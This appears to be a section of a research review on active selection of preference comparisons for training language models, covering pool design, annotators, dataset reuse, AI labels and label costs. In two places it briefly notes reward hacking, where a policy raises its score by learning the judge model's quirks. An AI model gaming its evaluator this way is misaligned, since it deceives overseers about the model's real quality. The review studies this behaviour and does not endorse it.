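Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active rule, no model above 7 billion parameters, and no tasks such as programming or long reasoning. Results also varied with the annotator. Their experiments are good evidence against this rule in online DPO, but they don't test infomax, the Fisher determinant or rules that reward variety.

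### Why the results differ

No experiment varies all the likely causes one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences from comparing studies.

The candidate pool probably matters most. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose from 100 responses per prompt, and ActiveUltraFeedback drew on 30 models. In such pools, a random pair is often much worse than the best pair. Oh and colleagues generated all their candidates with one fine-tuned policy, which probably made the responses more alike. They also argue that responses from the current policy are informative however the learner picks them.

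Active selection can still beat random sampling when the responses are on-policy. Asghari and colleagues' infomax learner beat random pairs while choosing among only 16 responses from the current policy. Their rule measured disagreement across an ensemble of reward models, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule used the policy's implicit rewards without estimating their uncertainty. A large difference in implicit reward between two responses often means that the policy has already learned the preference the label would provide.

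The benefit of active selection also depends on what the labels are used for. BAL-PM needed a third fewer labels to train a reward model, but infomax's results in ActiveUltraFeedback showed that a selection rule can help the reward model without helping the policy.

The experimental setup can exaggerate active selection's gain over random sampling. Random sampling looks worse when the pool contains many near-copies, as BAL-PM's pool did, or extra near-ties, as Das and colleagues' pool did. It also looks worse when only the active learner gets fresh responses. Tuning the active rule's settings to the benchmark also exaggerates the gain.

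Large batches make most active rules less effective, because every choice after the first in a batch relies on outdated estimates. Melo and colleagues point out that language-model projects need many annotators working in parallel. Shen and colleagues' Fisher rules did better with smaller batches, and Muldrew and colleagues expect the same of theirs. But large batches do not explain Oh and colleagues' result, because their policies trained on small batches throughout.

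Finally, a model supplied the labels in nearly all of these experiments. Simulated annotators often follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which favours selection rules derived from it. Unlike people, they don't tire or need more effort for a subtle comparison than for an obvious one. When the same model also judges the result, a policy can score higher by learning that model's quirks.

### Evidence from human annotators

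Christiano and colleagues did pay people to make comparisons, which took three to five seconds each. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, they were often about as useful as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because contractors made errors, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace. But every run with human labels used the disagreement rule, and the comparison with random selection used only simulated labels.

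Other experiments replayed labels that people had given earlier. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active selection on human judgements of summaries, while Melo and colleagues found that it needed about a third fewer labels on the same data. Such replays include real disagreement between people, but they cannot show how annotators would cope with a full day of actively selected comparisons.

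Those comparisons may be harder. If a rule lowers the average reward difference from 1 to 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time instead of 73%. The higher number of ties in *B-Pref* also suggests greater difficulty, although the teachers were simulated. However, the effect depends on the rule. Participants in Bıyık and colleagues' study found information-gain questions easier than volume-removal questions, and a rule that selects pairs with large gaps in quality should produce easier comparisons than random sampling.

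People can also help with the selection. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that sorts a robot's behaviours into a tree of similar clips. Users pick two groups to compare, and an active learner makes suggestions that they can ignore. In an expert evaluation, this produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs, and in a simulation on six tasks it raised the final reward by 69%. Both figures combine the effects of comparing groups and of choosing better comparisons. The paper also cites earlier work in which people choosing from a visual display overcame the "cold start", when an active learner has too few labels to choose well.

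### Reusing a selected dataset

Unlike a random sample, an actively selected dataset does not represent the pool it came from, but this need not bias the reward model. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a label given the difference vector, so choosing comparisons by their features does no harm if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, it fits best where the most comparisons were selected, and its errors elsewhere may be larger than they would be under random sampling.

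The bias can be hard to notice. Muldrew and colleagues compute a response's log-probability by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, so their entropy score tends to favour prompts with long answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that prompts on which several judges disagree may also have longer responses, or responses that hit the length limit, so a gain from selecting them might come from length rather than disagreement. The paper proposes comparing the selected set with a random set of the same size and with control sets matched on features such as length. Its pilot results include only the random comparison.

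Actively selected data can also be hard to reuse. In Lin's experiment, the best of three datasets for one version of a model was the worst for another, so data selected for the current policy may suit a later one poorly. A selected dataset is also a bad test set, because a score on it measures performance on unusual comparisons. If the selection rule chose each comparison with a known probability above zero, analysts can correct for this by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its probability. Rules that always take the top-scoring candidates give most of the pool a probability of zero, so weighting can't correct for them. Labelling a small random sample alongside the selected one avoids this problem.

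### Adding cheap AI labels

Active selection makes better use of a few expensive labels. A project can also add many cheap ones. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *COACT*, for reasoning problems with a definite final answer:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem. A solution's consistency is the share of solutions that reach the same answer.
2. The most consistent solution becomes the preferred response and the least consistent one the rejected response.
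3. An annotator checks the pairs whose preferred response has the lowest consistency.
4. The annotator also checks some high-consistency pairs, choosing problems that look least like those the model has already solved correctly. This is meant to catch mistakes that the model makes every time.
5. The model trains on the checked pairs and on the remaining high-consistency pairs, whose labels it supplied itself. It also writes new problems similar to ones it can solve.

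On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of the two tested models started at 23.5% accuracy. After four rounds it reached 43.6% with CoAct, 39.4% with Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule and 34.6% with random selection. CoAct's lead includes the effect of its extra pairs and problems, so it does not isolate the value of selection. The combined rule's 4.8-point lead over random selection is a better guide to that value, and it contrasts with Oh and colleagues' results. The reason may be that mathematics problems have definite answers, so a model's confident mistake is unlikely to reflect a difference in taste.

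Xu and colleagues also calculate what a noisy AI label is worth. With N_o correct labels and N_ai AI labels that are wrong with probability ε, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks by a factor of at least

√( 1 + N_ai(1 − 2ε)² / N_o ).

An AI label therefore counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one. At a 20% error rate, this is 0.36, so adding 10,000 AI labels to 1,000 correct ones reduces the shortfall by a factor of 2.1. If an AI label costs one cent, the equivalent of one correct label costs 2.8 cents. If human labels cost 50 cents each, active selection would have to eliminate 94% of them to be as cheap.

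The formula assumes errors are random. An AI annotator that consistently prefers long answers repeats the same mistake across 10,000 labels, and more labels would only reinforce that preference. This may be why AI labels brought most of their benefit early in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, while human labels kept helping.

### The break-even point

Suppose random sampling needs n labels at a price of c each, and active selection reaches the same quality with a fraction r of them. If selection costs s per label, active selection is cheaper when

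rn(c + s) < nc, or s/c < (1 − r)/r.

| Labels saved | r | Highest worthwhile selection cost, as a share of a label's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 11% |
| One third | 0.67 | 50% |
| Half | 0.50 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 900% |

Oh and colleagues' rule, for example, took an extra 172 seconds per query, which costs 14 cents at an assumed GPU price of $3 an hour. A query here could mean one comparison or a whole batch. If it means one comparison, the rule would need to save at least 22% of labels to break even when each label costs 50 cents, and 93% when each costs one cent. If it means a batch of 64, the extra cost is only 0.2 cents per label, and the required savings fall to less than 1% and about 18%. With human annotators, the rule's failure to save any labels is therefore a bigger problem than its speed.

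Computing made up a larger share of the cost in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. They estimated about $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for a day of training. Using a third fewer labels would have saved only about $12 per game.

If the selected comparisons are harder, and each takes k times as long to judge as a random one, the condition becomes s/c < 1/r − k. When k reaches 1.5, the extra judging time cancels out a one-third saving in labels, even if selection is free.

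Active selection also has fixed costs, such as building the system and buying validation data to tune it. Suppose a project would otherwise buy 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, and active selection needs a third fewer labels but adds 5 cents to the cost of each. The labeling bill falls from $5,000 to about $3,670, so active selection saves money only if the fixed costs are below about $1,330.
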